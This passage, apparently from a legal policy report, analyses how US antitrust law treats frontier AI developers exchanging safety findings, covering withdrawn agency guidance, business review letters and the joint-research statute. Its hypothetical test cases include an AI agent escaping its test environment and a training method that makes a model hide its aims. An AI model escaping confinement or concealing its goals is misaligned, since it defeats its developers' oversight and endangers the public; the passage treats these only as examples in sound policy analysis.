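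The boycott argument seems weaker than Singh suggests. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, so if Anthropic decided by itself who would get Mythos, there was no joint refusal. Singh says Glasswing is clearly concerted action, but a plaintiff would need evidence that the partners had a say in keeping others out. The plaintiff would also have to address the obvious security reason for limiting access, since every extra user increased the chance that an attacker would obtain the model.

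An exchange of findings between A, B and C carries more legal risk in that three competitors would be deciding together whom to tell, but less in that they could easily warn D without making it a full member. The developers could reduce the risk further by publishing their admission criteria and tying them to security, so that any company with adequate protection could join. They could also withhold the most dangerous technical details from companies that do not qualify. The Forum's plan to try sharing with developers outside its membership would help both legally and with safety.

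### The agency guidance that no longer exists

Until recently, companies could use two sets of agency guidance to tell which exchanges and collaborations were safe. Both defined "safety zones", where the agencies would bring a case only in extraordinary circumstances. A DOJ (Department of Justice) paper explains that the agencies could still challenge conduct inside these zones.

The older guidance concerned health care. The agencies issued it in 1993 and expanded it in 1996, and according to ITIF, companies in other industries treated its rules on information exchange as generally applicable. An exchange was in the safety zone if:

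- a third party managed the collection of data
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five participants contributed to each statistic
- no participant's data made up more than 25% of any statistic
- nobody could work out another participant's data from the result.

The Justice Department withdrew this guidance in February 2023, and the FTC later did the same.

A, B and C would not have qualified. The safe harbor requires at least five contributors, and with only three, at least one must supply a third or more of the statistic, which exceeds the limit on any one company's share. The Forum's six members could have met both numerical tests, since equal contributions would be about 17% each. But they would have learned only an average score that was at least three months old. Three months is a long delay for a warning about a biological weapon, and B could not learn from an average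 which training method is faulty.

The broader guidance was the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the agencies issued in 2000. Its general safety zone covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. ICLE notes that the zone excluded agreements that are illegal per se or that the agencies would challenge without a detailed market analysis. The leading developers would almost certainly have failed the 20% test, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together must exceed that share in any plausible market for frontier models.

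The 2000 guidelines also had a separate zone for research, which might have been more useful. It applied when at least three independent research efforts, besides the collaboration itself, had the assets and the incentive to do closely similar work. If only three developers took part, they could point to others such as Meta and SpaceXAI, though they might have to argue that a third was close enough. If all six Forum members joined, they would need to find three comparable programs outside the Forum, probably including Chinese ones. A simple warning probably would not have counted as joint research, though joint testing would have been more likely to.

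The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The FTC voted 3-2, with Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, dissenting. The agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected the case law, relied on outdated methods and failed to address new technologies, including AI. They also objected that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. The FTC advised businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead.

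The leading developers probably lost little in practice, since they had only an uncertain claim to one of the three zones. They did lose an official explanation of how the agencies analyze collaborations, which a cautious in-house lawyer could have cited when approving an exchange. Smaller developers lost more, because a group of startups with a combined share below 20% would have had a reasonably clear answer.

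### The 2026 inquiry

On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance and what it should contain. In the FTC announcement, Ferguson said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked specifically about information and data sharing, but their published examples did not mention AI safety. Comments were first due in April, but the agencies extended the deadline to May 21, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

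Several organizations used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, made the most direct request, asking for safe harbors for both AI safety and AI security. It said the protection should extend beyond cyberattacks to problems such as a model drifting from its intended behavior. Under that proposal, all three test cases could qualify. But the institute also endorsed limits suggested by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel. One would exclude competitively sensitive information that a collaboration does not need, so A would still have to justify mentioning its stage of training. The institute also asked the agencies to update their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which was not part of the withdrawals.

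Other comments mostly dealt with safety zones in general:

- ICLE asked the agencies to restore the 20% zone and create a 25% one for research, with two years' grace for collaborations that outgrow it. A 25% limit would still probably exclude the leading developers. ICLE's data-sharing proposal would help them more, because it has no limit on market share.
- ITIF wanted the health-care rules back as a minimum, with additional protection for exchanges that carry little risk.
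- TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, called the old research zone "comparatively narrow, static, and under-theorized".
- American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), from a group that favors strong enforcement, urged the agencies to preserve the main themes of the 2000 guidelines in any new version.

Most of these groups favor lighter regulation of business, so their agreement on safe harbors is not surprising. The American Antitrust Institute's comment is stronger evidence that restoring some general guidance would not be very controversial, though a rule specifically for AI developers might be.

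The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they did not appear to have published a draft by early December. One expert in the Chamber's November survey wished for more confidence that today's agencies would do the job well.

Recent remarks by officials give little idea of what new guidance would contain. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion when he said he was suspicious of AI companies that want both regulation and an exemption. He was responding to Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than permission to share a test result. The administration's reaction, reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, also concerned a broad exemption for slowing development.

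A senior US official quoted in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* was less hostile, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem. Only the developers can supply those details, and so far they have said more in public about wanting permission than about exactly what they would tell each other.

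## What protection does a business review letter give?

Developers can already describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. A favorable letter makes the Department unlikely to bring a case, but it does not stop anyone else from suing.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), but the program was inactive from the start of the Biden administration. Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, reopened it on July 8, 2026.

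### How the procedure works

The Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* requires companies to apply in writing and allows them to ask only about proposed conduct. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their agreement in 2025, so any request from them would probably have to cover a new or wider exchange.

A letter covers only the companies that join the request. If A and B apply and C does not, C cannot rely on the letter even if it takes part in the same exchange.

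The applicants must make "full and true disclosure". They have to supply background information, copies of all the relevant agreements and a detailed statement of any oral understandings. If A, B and C privately expected each other to postpone a launch after a serious warning, they would have to tell the Division. For information exchanges, the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what applicants can submit at the start to speed things up. The list includes:

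- a sample of all the information they plan to exchange
- a description of the market, including competitors outside the exchange and the ten largest customers
- any safeguards that keep one company's information from its competitors
- documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal or how it would affect competition.

The third item is awkward for frontier developers, because warnings are often meant to tell competitors something about one company's model. The developers would have to explain which facts they need to share and how they would withhold the rest.

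The Division can also conduct its own investigation. It may then state its present enforcement intention, decline to give a view, or take some other position or action it considers appropriate. An encouraging phone call from an official gives no protection, because only a signed letter does.

The Department aims to answer applicants who submit everything on the list within 60 to 90 days, but says this is not a deadline. The Division generally took three to six months when the program was last active. Morrison Foerster warns that it may now take longer because the Division is short of staff.

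When the Division answers, it publishes the request and its reply. It releases the supporting information within 30 days, unless the applicants persuade it to wait. The same rules apply if it declines to give a view, so developers could end up with a published request and no protection. They can withdraw a request at any time, but the Division may keep their documents and use them "for all governmental purposes", so a developer's account of an incident could presumably reach other agencies.

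The Division can change its mind, since a letter states only the Division's intention on the date it is issued. According to the regulation, the Division has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had said it would not challenge, provided that the applicants had disclosed everything. The regulation makes no similar statement about civil cases.

The Division used this freedom in August 2026, when it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote their shares. The Division explained in *Justice Department Withdraws Business Review Letter Issued to Proxy Advisory Firm* that ISS had promised not to advise on companies' business operations but now did so. It also objected that ISS and one competitor controlled more than 90% of the market. Both reasons are relevant to frontier developers, whose market is also concentrated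 and whose products change much faster than shareholder voting does.

### Advisory opinions from the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission has a similar procedure. A company describes a proposed course of action, and the commissioners or their staff give advice. The commissioners answer mainly when a question is new and substantial or when the public has a significant interest in the answer, and a request about dangerous capability findings could qualify on both grounds. The FTC publishes the request and its advice, subject to limits on disclosing confidential information.

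An opinion from the FTC's commissioners is safer than a business review letter in one respect. The commissioners can revoke it, but under the FTC's rules they will not proceed against a company for what it did in good-faith reliance on the opinion, as long as the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to. Staff opinions don't carry this protection, and the money-transmission companies that wanted to share a database of dropped agents had only a staff opinion.

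Neither agency's answer binds the other. The Justice Department is the more natural choice for frontier developers because it alone can prosecute and has already answered requests about sharing security information. Just Security calls both procedures too slow when companies need to collaborate urgently.

### Who can still sue

A favorable business review letter does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers who sued in September 2026, and it does not limit the damages they can recover.

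State attorneys general can also sue despite a letter. Florida's attorney general brought an antitrust suit over proxy advice in November 2025 (Jones Day, *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry*, 2026), about nine months before the Division withdrew the ISS letter. Foreign authorities can ignore a letter too, because it states only how the Division intends to apply US antitrust law.

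Courts decide for themselves whether an exchange is lawful. A judge might find the Division's reasoning persuasive, and a letter would help show that the companies acted in good faith. But good faith is not a defense under the rule of reason if the exchange harmed competition.

The request could even help a plaintiff. The developers would be publicly admitting that they had agreed to exchange information, and an agreement is often the hardest thing to prove in a section 1 case. The request would also list what they had promised not to share, so if one of A's researchers later mentioned a release date, the plaintiff could point to the broken promise.

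A letter would still be useful, because a cautious in-house lawyer would find it much easier to approve a message that fits a plan the Division has reviewed. Plaintiffs' lawyers might also be less willing to invest in a case against conduct that federal enforcers had examined and decided not to challenge.

### The closest precedents

In October 2000 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division sent a business review letter to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organization that wanted energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity. According to the letter, the companies would share two main kinds of information. The first was good practice, such as how to look for weaknesses and recover from an attack. The second was specific weaknesses in their equipment and computer systems, including security test results and possible fixes. EPRI said the program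 might later include reports of attacks as they happened.

EPRI also accepted several limits:

- All the information would relate directly to physical security or cybersecurity.
- Nobody would share a company's prices, capacity or future plans.
- Neither EPRI nor any participant would recommend for or against a particular product, and each company would make its own purchasing decisions.
- Any company directly involved in producing or distributing energy could join on equal terms.

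The Division said it was not inclined to challenge the program, mainly because the program was restricted to security matters and banned discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. It added that the exchange could help competition if it made security cheaper and consumers benefited from the savings.

The Division had imposed similar limits on a securities industry association whose members wanted to exchange information about the Year 2000 computer problem. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Antitrust Division Approves Securities Industry Y2K Plan*, the worry was that competitors who met to discuss a shared technical fault might go on to discuss prices. The Year 2000 problem resembles the misalignment finding because many companies had the same fault and each had to fix its own systems.

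The second major precedent came in October 2014, when the Department of Justice announced that it would not challenge CyberPoint's plan to run TruSTAR, short for "True Security Through Anonymous Reporting". The platform would let members share data about threats and incidents and work out remedies.

TruSTAR's request was the first of its kind that the Division had answered since it and the FTC issued a joint policy statement on cybersecurity that April. According to the National Law Review, the agencies ask under the statement how far an exchange improves security and efficiency, what kind of information it involves, and whether it is likely to harm competition. The agencies wrote in the statement that cyber threat information is usually very technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. They also cited the EPRI letter as earlier guidance, which shows that a letter can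 influence their approach long after it is issued. But Venable's *DOJ Letter on Cybersecurity Offers Guidance for Association-Sponsored Information Exchanges* (2014) treated the TruSTAR letter as a reminder that trade associations should check their own exchanges for antitrust risk, not as a general approval.

In the three test cases, A would be telling B and C about a defect in its own product, which competes with theirs. This is an important difference from the precedents, in which the energy companies discussed flaws in equipment they bought from others and TruSTAR's members discussed attacks on their systems.

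### The pandemic letters

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Division showed that it can answer requests within days. In March 2020 it and the FTC announced that they would try to answer pandemic-related requests within seven calendar days of receiving all the necessary information. Five medical suppliers, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, applied on March 30 and received an answer on April 4, according to JD Supra (2020). According to Law360's *DOJ OKs Medical Supply Partnership For COVID-19 Response*, Makan Delrahim, who then led the Division, said his staff had finished "in days a review process that ordinarily takes many months".

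The suppliers had an unusual advantage because two federal agencies had asked them to cooperate and they had already started. AmerisourceBergen, another distributor, later obtained a separate letter for conduct that overlapped significantly with theirs. In that letter, the Department of Justice relied partly on what its antitrust staff had seen while working alongside the companies. The Department would have no such observations to rely on if researchers arranged an exchange of AI findings among themselves.

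A third letter is closer to the developers' situation. Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca, Amgen and three other companies wanted to exchange limited information about manufacturing antibody treatments for COVID-19. Unlike the two earlier plans, this one did not involve direct collaboration with the government (World Law Group, 2020). The companies promised to limit the exchange to these treatments and to end it once it was no longer necessary. So the Division has accepted an exchange of production information between potential competitors, but only for a narrow purpose during an emergency. The agencies do not appear to have offered a similar fast track for AI.

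### What developers could ask for

A, B and C could base a request for a standing exchange on these letters. In outline, it might contain the following terms:

1. *Parties.* Each developer signs the request, and so does an intermediary such as the Forum. Other developers can join if they meet published security requirements.
2. *Purpose.* The companies warn each other about serious dangers so that each can test and repair its own models.
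3. *Information covered.* They may share test methods, the nature of a harmful ability, whether a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold, how an incident happened, the technical cause of a misalignment finding, and possible fixes.
4. *Information excluded.* They may not share prices, customers, computing capacity, release dates, stages of training, detailed scores of unreleased models, or product plans.
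5. *Handling.* A lawyer or the intermediary checks each message before it goes out. Only safety and security staff receive it, and the companies keep a record.
6. *Independent decisions.* Nobody recommends a delay or asks what another company will do. Each developer decides alone how to respond.
7. *Oversight.* The Division can inspect the record, and the companies tell it before they add a new kind of information.

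The fourth and sixth terms matter most, since the Division relied on similar promises from EPRI. The last term goes further than EPRI did. It might reassure the Division about a concentrated industry, but it would also give enforcers an ongoing record of the companies' safety problems.

Under these terms A could send most of its *evaluation result*. The test and the nature of the threat resemble the security test results in EPRI's program. The statement that an unreleased model crossed the threshold is harder to fit within the terms, because rivals could infer a future product from it and EPRI had excluded future plans. The Division might accept the statement if the intermediary removed A's name, though B and C could often guess the source. The letter would not cover the stage of training. A could ask for an exception when timing is essential to the warning, but the Division has not allowed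 that much in any of the security letters.

The *incident* is the easiest of the three. TruSTAR's members shared incident data and remedies, and EPRI's program allowed for reports of attacks in progress. It should not matter much that A's own agent was the attacker, because the useful information is still how it got in and out of computer systems.

The *misalignment finding* has no close precedent among the security letters. The antibody letter is the nearest comparison, because A would be describing a fault in how it makes its product. Sharing one faulty step rather than a whole production process counts strongly in A's favor. The sixth term is the difficulty, because A can explain what went wrong and which fix worked, as EPRI's participants could, but should not propose that all three companies abandon the method.

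### Findings that nobody has made yet

A letter about a single finding would be almost useless, because even the five days the medical suppliers waited is a long time if a dangerous agent is loose, and three months is far too long. The developers therefore need one letter that covers future findings.

It seems possible for a letter to cover findings that nobody has made yet. When the Division answered EPRI, nobody knew which weaknesses the energy companies would discover, so it reviewed the categories of information and the limits on them. Frontier developers could likewise submit a realistic sample for each category. They would do better to define the categories by what a message contains than by the danger it concerns. A category limited to biological weapons would exclude a finding that a model could disable power grids, but "a test method and whether a model crossed its threshold" would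 cover findings about either danger.

The request cannot be too general. If it covered "any information relevant to safety", the Division could not tell whether the exchange would include launch plans and might decline to answer. The ISS letter shows what can happen when the conduct goes beyond what the parties described. If the developers began to exchange something new, such as parts of their models for joint testing, they would need to go back to the Division and probably wait for another answer.

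It is unclear whether a business review letter would cover a developer that joined the exchange after the request. EPRI applied on behalf of itself and its members and kept membership open, but the regulation denies protection to any party that does not join the request. A cautious developer would therefore ask for its own letter, as AmerisourceBergen did.

### Can the request stay secret?

The Division publishes requests so that other businesses can learn from them, which is a problem when a request contains information that could help someone build a weapon. Applicants can ask it to delay publication of particular documents, but the Department makes the final decision. They must identify the exact passages, state the shortest period of secrecy they need, and show good cause, for example that disclosure would harm their competitive position. The publication policy is also subject to statutes,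 executive orders and the national interest, and a working test for biological weapons planning would have a good claim to protection on national interest grounds.

But the developers could avoid most of the problem by choosing their samples carefully. The Division needs to know what kind of information they will exchange, and it can judge that without seeing instructions for making a weapon. The developers could submit findings about models already on the market, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, or an invented finding with realistic detail. The samples would have to be representative, though. If the real messages contained much more commercial information, the developers would not have made full disclosure and could not safely rely on the letter.

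Trade secrets are harder to protect this way. A sample misalignment finding has to show how much A would reveal about its training, and A may not want even that much to reach the Division or, later, the public.

### Has any developer asked for a letter?

Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any frontier developer appears to have publicly requested or received a business review letter on safety information by early December 2026. The business review program was inactive when the Forum's members signed their agreement in March 2025, so the legal protections the Forum mentions almost certainly do not include such a letter.

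A request could be pending without the public knowing, because the Division publishes requests only when it answers them. At the usual pace, it would answer a request made in September 2026 between December 2026 and March 2027. However, the senior official's remark that September about needing to hear more suggests no detailed request had arrived by then.

The companies are known to have sought something much broader. Law360 reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which a letter could not provide. They may also think a letter offers too little protection to justify publishing their plans, especially since a public refusal would leave them worse off than before.

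A request about adversarial distillation might be an easier first step. The Trump administration promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against it, according to Just Security, and the information they would exchange about suspicious accounts closely resembles the information in the EPRI and TruSTAR letters. A favorable answer would show how the Division views an exchange between these competitors, though it would not cover A's three messages.

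## What does the joint-research statute protect?

The Research and Production Act reduces the risk from private lawsuits, which a business review letter does not reduce. Companies that do research together under a contract automatically get review under the rule of reason. If they also notify the government, a plaintiff that wins against them recovers only its actual losses. Neither protection requires approval. But the Act protects joint ventures, and a warning from one frontier developer to another may not be part of one.

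### Why Congress passed it

In the early 1980s, a group of American technology companies set up the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to do basic research together. The Justice Department gave MCC an informal go-ahead, but MCC's backers asked Congress to free joint research from the threat of antitrust suits and damages altogether. Price, of the computer company Control Data, complained that the Department "seems to enjoy the uncertainty" about possible antitrust action (Multinational Monitor, 1984).

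The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 kept joint research subject to antitrust law, but it guaranteed that courts would apply the rule of reason and limited damages for ventures that notified the government. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was one of the first ventures formed under the act, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992).

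In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint production and gave it its present name. In the findings of the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, Congress said that people may have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to cooperation that helps competition, so clarification would be useful. (A 2004 amendment added standards bodies, which have their own rules.) Felstead sees a parallel with frontier developers, because the Act's original supporters also argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology. But MCC's members wanted to invent things together, whereas A made its discoveries alone and wants to tell B and C about them.

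### What counts as a joint venture

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture as a group of activities that two or more parties carry out for certain purposes. The purposes most relevant to safety work are:

- theoretical analysis, experimentation, or the systematic study of observable facts
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
- turning technical findings into practical applications for experiment or demonstration, including the testing of "models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes"
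- the "collection, exchange, and analysis" of research or production information.

Felstead thinks the statute would probably cover developers who jointly design red-teaming protocols (tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave) or exchange technical benchmarks, because it refers to testing models. Congress wrote those words in 1984 and listed models alongside prototypes and equipment, so it may have meant physical models. The word "experimentation" may therefore be a safer basis. Either way, a program in which A, B and C write a weapons-planning test together, run it and compare the results looks like joint research.

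A bare warning fits less well. It most obviously belongs in the last category, but Congress joined that category's three nouns with "and", so a plaintiff could argue that B and C merely received information and that nobody collected or analyzed anything together. The developers could answer this argument by agreeing to study each warning jointly, for example by having B and C repeat A's test and report what they find.

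Joint production ventures must meet two extra conditions to limit damages that research ventures don't face. If the developers built a safety filter together and each installed it in its own products, that would probably count as production. The venture's main production facilities would have to be in the United States, and any foreign company that controlled a member would have to come from a country that treats American companies equally in such ventures. Most countries meet the second condition, according to the Department of Justice's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a chapter of the manual for its antitrust staff.

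### What changes in a lawsuit

The guarantee bars courts from treating the venture's conduct as illegal per se under federal antitrust law or similar state laws. Courts must consider all relevant factors affecting competition, including effects on research as well as on products. When defining the market, they must also consider worldwide capacity where appropriate, which could help American developers if the court counted their Chinese competitors.

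This guarantee adds little to a simple exchange of findings, because the Supreme Court already applied the rule of reason to information exchanges in *Gypsum*. It helps a joint testing program more, because the program's contract may contain terms that a plaintiff could call a cartel. It probably doesn't help with the problem from *Professional Engineers*, since the Act directs courts to consider factors "affecting competition" and does not mention safety.

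The limit on damages is more valuable. It applies to private plaintiffs, to state attorneys general who sue for their residents, and to damages claims under state laws that resemble the antitrust laws. Covering state-law claims is important because some states, including California, also allow treble damages. The developers would also owe the plaintiffs' legal fees and interest, which normally runs from the earliest provable injury until the judgment. Three years of simple interest at 4% would add $24 million to the $200 million loss in the earlier example.

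A defendant that wins an antitrust case ordinarily pays its own legal costs. In a case about a joint venture, the Act also requires the court to make the losing plaintiff pay those costs if the claim, or the plaintiff's behavior during the case, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. Developers would still bear their own costs in many of the cases they won, because a plaintiff who loses with a respectable argument doesn't have to cover them.

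### How developers would notify the government

The rule of reason and the rule on fees apply automatically, as the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains. To limit damages, the developers have to go through these steps:

1. They sign a written agreement to form the venture.
2. Within 90 days, one of them files a notification with both the Justice Department and the FTC. For a research venture this is a letter that gives the venture's name, its members' names and addresses, and its nature and objectives. They attach a draft of the public notice.
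3. The Department shows them its version of the notice and asks for any objections within two working days. They can withdraw at this point but then lose the protection.
4. The Department publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, within 30 days of receiving the filing.

The limit on damages takes effect when the Department publishes the notice or, if the Department is late, at the end of the 30 days. The Department is sometimes months late. MLCommons, an association that develops ways to measure AI systems, filed an update on December 2, 2024, and the Department published it on March 7, 2025, according to a later Department notice. A defense research consortium called DIBC waited four months in 2024, according to another notice. The Act seems to make the protection depend on eventual publication, so a delay leaves members uncertain until the notice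 appears, but their protection then dates from the thirtieth day.

These delays are less serious than they look, because the limit applies to any claim filed after the notification takes effect, provided the conduct falls within the notification's scope. On this wording, A could send a warning the day after signing the agreement and notify the government a month later, and the limit would still apply to anyone who sued after that notification took effect. To recover treble damages, a plaintiff would have to sue within weeks of an exchange it probably didn't know about.

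The Department's staff read each filing for signs of an antitrust problem and can open an inquiry. They prepare the public notice either way, and the Department does not decide whether it approves of the venture. A nervous in-house lawyer might dislike drawing the enforcers' attention to the venture without getting an opinion from them.

Notification protects secrecy much better than a business review letter does. The public notice names the members and describes their plans in general terms, and the rest of the filing is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The developers don't have to submit any findings, even as samples. The joint-research statute also makes the filing admissible in court only to show that a defendant qualifies for the limit on damages. A plaintiff therefore probably couldn't use the filing to prove that the developers had agreed to exchange information,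 but could still demand a copy of their contract.

The venture's filing must describe its activities broadly enough to cover what the developers do. "AI safety research" might not clearly include an incident that involved a commercial product. A better description would mention test methods, evaluation results, incident data and the causes of misalignment. Naming these categories reveals nothing about a particular model. The venture must file again within 90 days of any change in its membership, and must also file again to extend the protection to new activities.

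### What the Act leaves out

The definition of a joint venture excludes eight activities. An excluded activity is not necessarily illegal, but ordinary antitrust law applies to it, including treble damages. The wording suggests that only the excluded activity loses protection, so one bad clause should not expose the whole venture. Six of the exclusions could plausibly affect safety work:

| Excluded activity | Exception | Example |
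|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | The venture reasonably requires the information | A tells B when it will release a model |
| Exchanging information about production outside the venture | The venture reasonably requires the information | A tells B how far a model's training has progressed |
| Restricting or requiring the marketing, distribution or provision of a member's products | Only for the venture's own products and intellectual property | A and B agree to limit access to their new models |
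| Restricting or requiring production outside the venture | None | A and B agree to stop using a training method |
| Dividing a market | None | A takes business customers and B takes consumers |
| Restricting or requiring the sharing of developments made outside the venture, or participation in other research | Only as far as reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of confidential information or results | A must give B a tool that A built alone |

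The first two exclusions are more flexible than the terms of EPRI's business review letter, which ruled out any exchange about capacity or future plans. Under the Act, A could share even its model's stage of training if the venture reasonably required it, but A would have to explain why a vaguer warning would not be enough. A safety venture is unlikely to need a release date.

The restrictions on products and production have no exception for necessity, so Felstead doubts that the Act covers an agreement to pause development, which he considers one of the more important forms of cooperation.

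The same wording could affect joint testing. A contract that obliges A to let B test an unreleased model literally requires the "provision" of a member's product. A court might well decide that Congress meant sales to customers, but developers can avoid the question if each runs the shared test on its own model. Many would prefer this anyway because it keeps their unreleased models away from competitors.

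### Could a contract require developers to share their own findings?

B and C would want a contract that requires A to send warnings, not one that merely permits it. If sharing were optional, A could withhold its most embarrassing findings, which may be the ones its competitors most need. But the Act excludes any agreement to "restrict or require" the sharing of "inventions, developments, products, processes, or services" that did not come from the venture. All three test cases concern discoveries that A made by itself. If these count as "developments", the Act does not cover a duty to share them.

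The developers have two good arguments that their findings are not "developments". First, the other words in the list describe things that a company makes or sells, so "developments" probably means new technology and not facts about how a model behaves. Second, the Act expressly protects the exchange of research information, and that protection would be much weaker if members could exchange only what they had discovered together, or could never commit to an exchange.

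A plaintiff could reply that Congress wanted companies to keep control of their independent work, and that a mandatory exchange reduces their incentive to do it. If A must give B every test it invents, B may invent fewer of its own. This reply is weaker for test scores, which are facts, than for new tests, which look more like inventions, or training methods, which are "processes" in the ordinary sense of the word. A duty to report that a model crossed a danger threshold is therefore probably safe, but a duty to hand over the test or explain the training method is doubtful.

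The developers could reduce the doubt by doing more of the work inside the venture. If the contract requires each member to run the venture's test on every new model and report the result, that result arguably comes from the venture. This would work well for the first test case, because the developers can agree in advance to test for weapons planning. It would not help with surprises such as the incident, or with deception that A happened to notice in its own research.

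Alternatively, the contract could leave sharing optional but require each developer to keep warnings confidential and use them only for safety, as the Forum's members have agreed to do. These promises restrict what B may do with A's information, but they fit the exception for preventing misappropriation. They also help show that the members have a contract, which a plaintiff might dispute if nobody had promised anything.

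### The test cases under a standing program

Suppose A, B and C have signed a contract to develop tests, exchange findings and analyze them together, and have notified the government.

The *evaluation result* is mostly research information. The Act should cover the test and the score, even though the model is unreleased, because B and C need both to judge whether their own models have the same ability. If a plaintiff objected that the score gives clues about a future product, the developers would have to show that their research reasonably required sharing it. They would have to show the same for the stage of training, and would be less likely to succeed.

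An account of the *incident* plausibly falls within the definition as information from an experiment, because A's agent escaped from a test environment. If the agent had escaped while working for a customer, a plaintiff could argue that A was sharing news about a product rather than research. The developers would have a better answer if they pooled their incident reports and looked for patterns, since that is a systematic study of observable facts.

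The *misalignment finding* fits the definition best, because learning why a training method makes a model hide its aims is clearly research. The three companies can study the method together and test a replacement, but the exclusions become a problem if they agree to abandon the old method, because that agreement would restrict how each company produces its own models. Each should therefore decide alone whether to change.

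### An urgent call between researchers

Now suppose that A and B have no contract, A's agent escapes, and one of A's researchers phones a friend at B about it. Felstead points out that the definition of a joint venture seems broad enough to cover informal cooperation, but that the statute guarantees the rule of reason only to a person "making or performing a contract" to carry out a venture. The phone call would probably get no protection. If B's researcher promised to keep the news confidential, the two companies might arguably have an oral contract, but the limit on damages requires a written agreement.

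Just Security objects more broadly that formal contracts will often be unhelpful or inappropriate in such fast-moving research, so notification will "generally not be available".

This argument is only partly convincing, because developers can sign a contract long before an emergency. Developers who called each other on a Saturday night would then be performing the existing contract, and they wouldn't have to file anything new if the original notification covered incidents. The Forum's six members have already signed one information-sharing agreement, so expecting a second is reasonable.

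The objection is much stronger for companies that have no standing relationship. If A discovers that D, a startup outside the program, uses the faulty training method, the two could sign a one-page agreement and notify the government within the 90-day period, but D's lawyers would want to review the agreement first. D might also reasonably ask why it needs a joint venture to receive a warning. A would probably do better to send a carefully limited message and rely on ordinary antitrust law.

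### Which ventures have filed?

MLCommons is the closest comparison. Its original notification, published in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020), listed among its members Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia, Intel, Alibaba, Baidu's American subsidiary, several universities and one individual. It mainly planned joint research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning". The Department published the notice two weeks after MLCommons filed, and the association was still filing updates in 2026.

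This shows that competing AI companies can use the Act for joint testing, and that the government will accept a very general description of the work. The notice even included any other activities the board might approve, although a court might hesitate to extend the limit on damages to such an open-ended category. MLCommons differs from the exchange in the test cases because it planned to publish its results, whereas A would want to keep a weapons-planning test secret.

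Organizations that work on biological threats have also filed. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) lists Blueprint Biosecurity and several diagnostics companies among the members of the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle.

No venture for sharing dangerous capability findings between frontier developers appears to have filed a notification, and that includes the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement. A notification gives lasting protection only if the Department publishes it, so a filing from 2025 would almost certainly be public by now. The 90-day deadline for that agreement passed in mid-2025, so the Forum would probably need a new agreement before it could file.

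The absence of a filing is some evidence that treble damages are not the main thing stopping developers from sharing. If they were, someone would probably have filed by now, since a letter of a few pages could have cut the companies' exposure to private damages by two thirds. Perhaps their lawyers thought the exchange was safe enough without a filing, or doubted that a voluntary arrangement counted as a joint venture. The companies may also have preferred not to invite a review by the Department's staff.

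### Proposals to amend the Act

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the exclusions to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. Developers would have to agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, and Congress could limit the exception to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. Regulators could still challenge anticompetitive conduct.

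The proposal's main attraction is that it builds on a statute that courts and companies have used for four decades. Its weakness is that the Act offers only the rule of reason and a limit on damages. Developers would still have to justify a pause that reduces competition, and after *Professional Engineers* they could not do so simply by arguing that it prevented a catastrophe. Unless Congress also told courts to consider safety, the amendment might reduce the damages developers pay if they lose without making them much more likely to win.

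Smaller changes would do more to help companies share findings. Congress could extend the guarantee and the limit on damages to good-faith warnings that companies send without a contract, if they notify the government afterward. It could also state that evaluation results, incident data and misalignment findings are not "developments", so that a venture could require its members to share them. Both changes would avoid the harder question of restricting output.

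Just Security's writers prefer a separate statute, the Schiff-Banks bill, to the Act's formal procedure. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, suggests that the agencies build on the Act through new guidance, which would not depend on Congress. The agencies would say that they will not ordinarily challenge AI ventures limited to research, testing and development before commercial release. The members would have to remain free to compete, and safeguards would have to control any sensitive information the project did not need.

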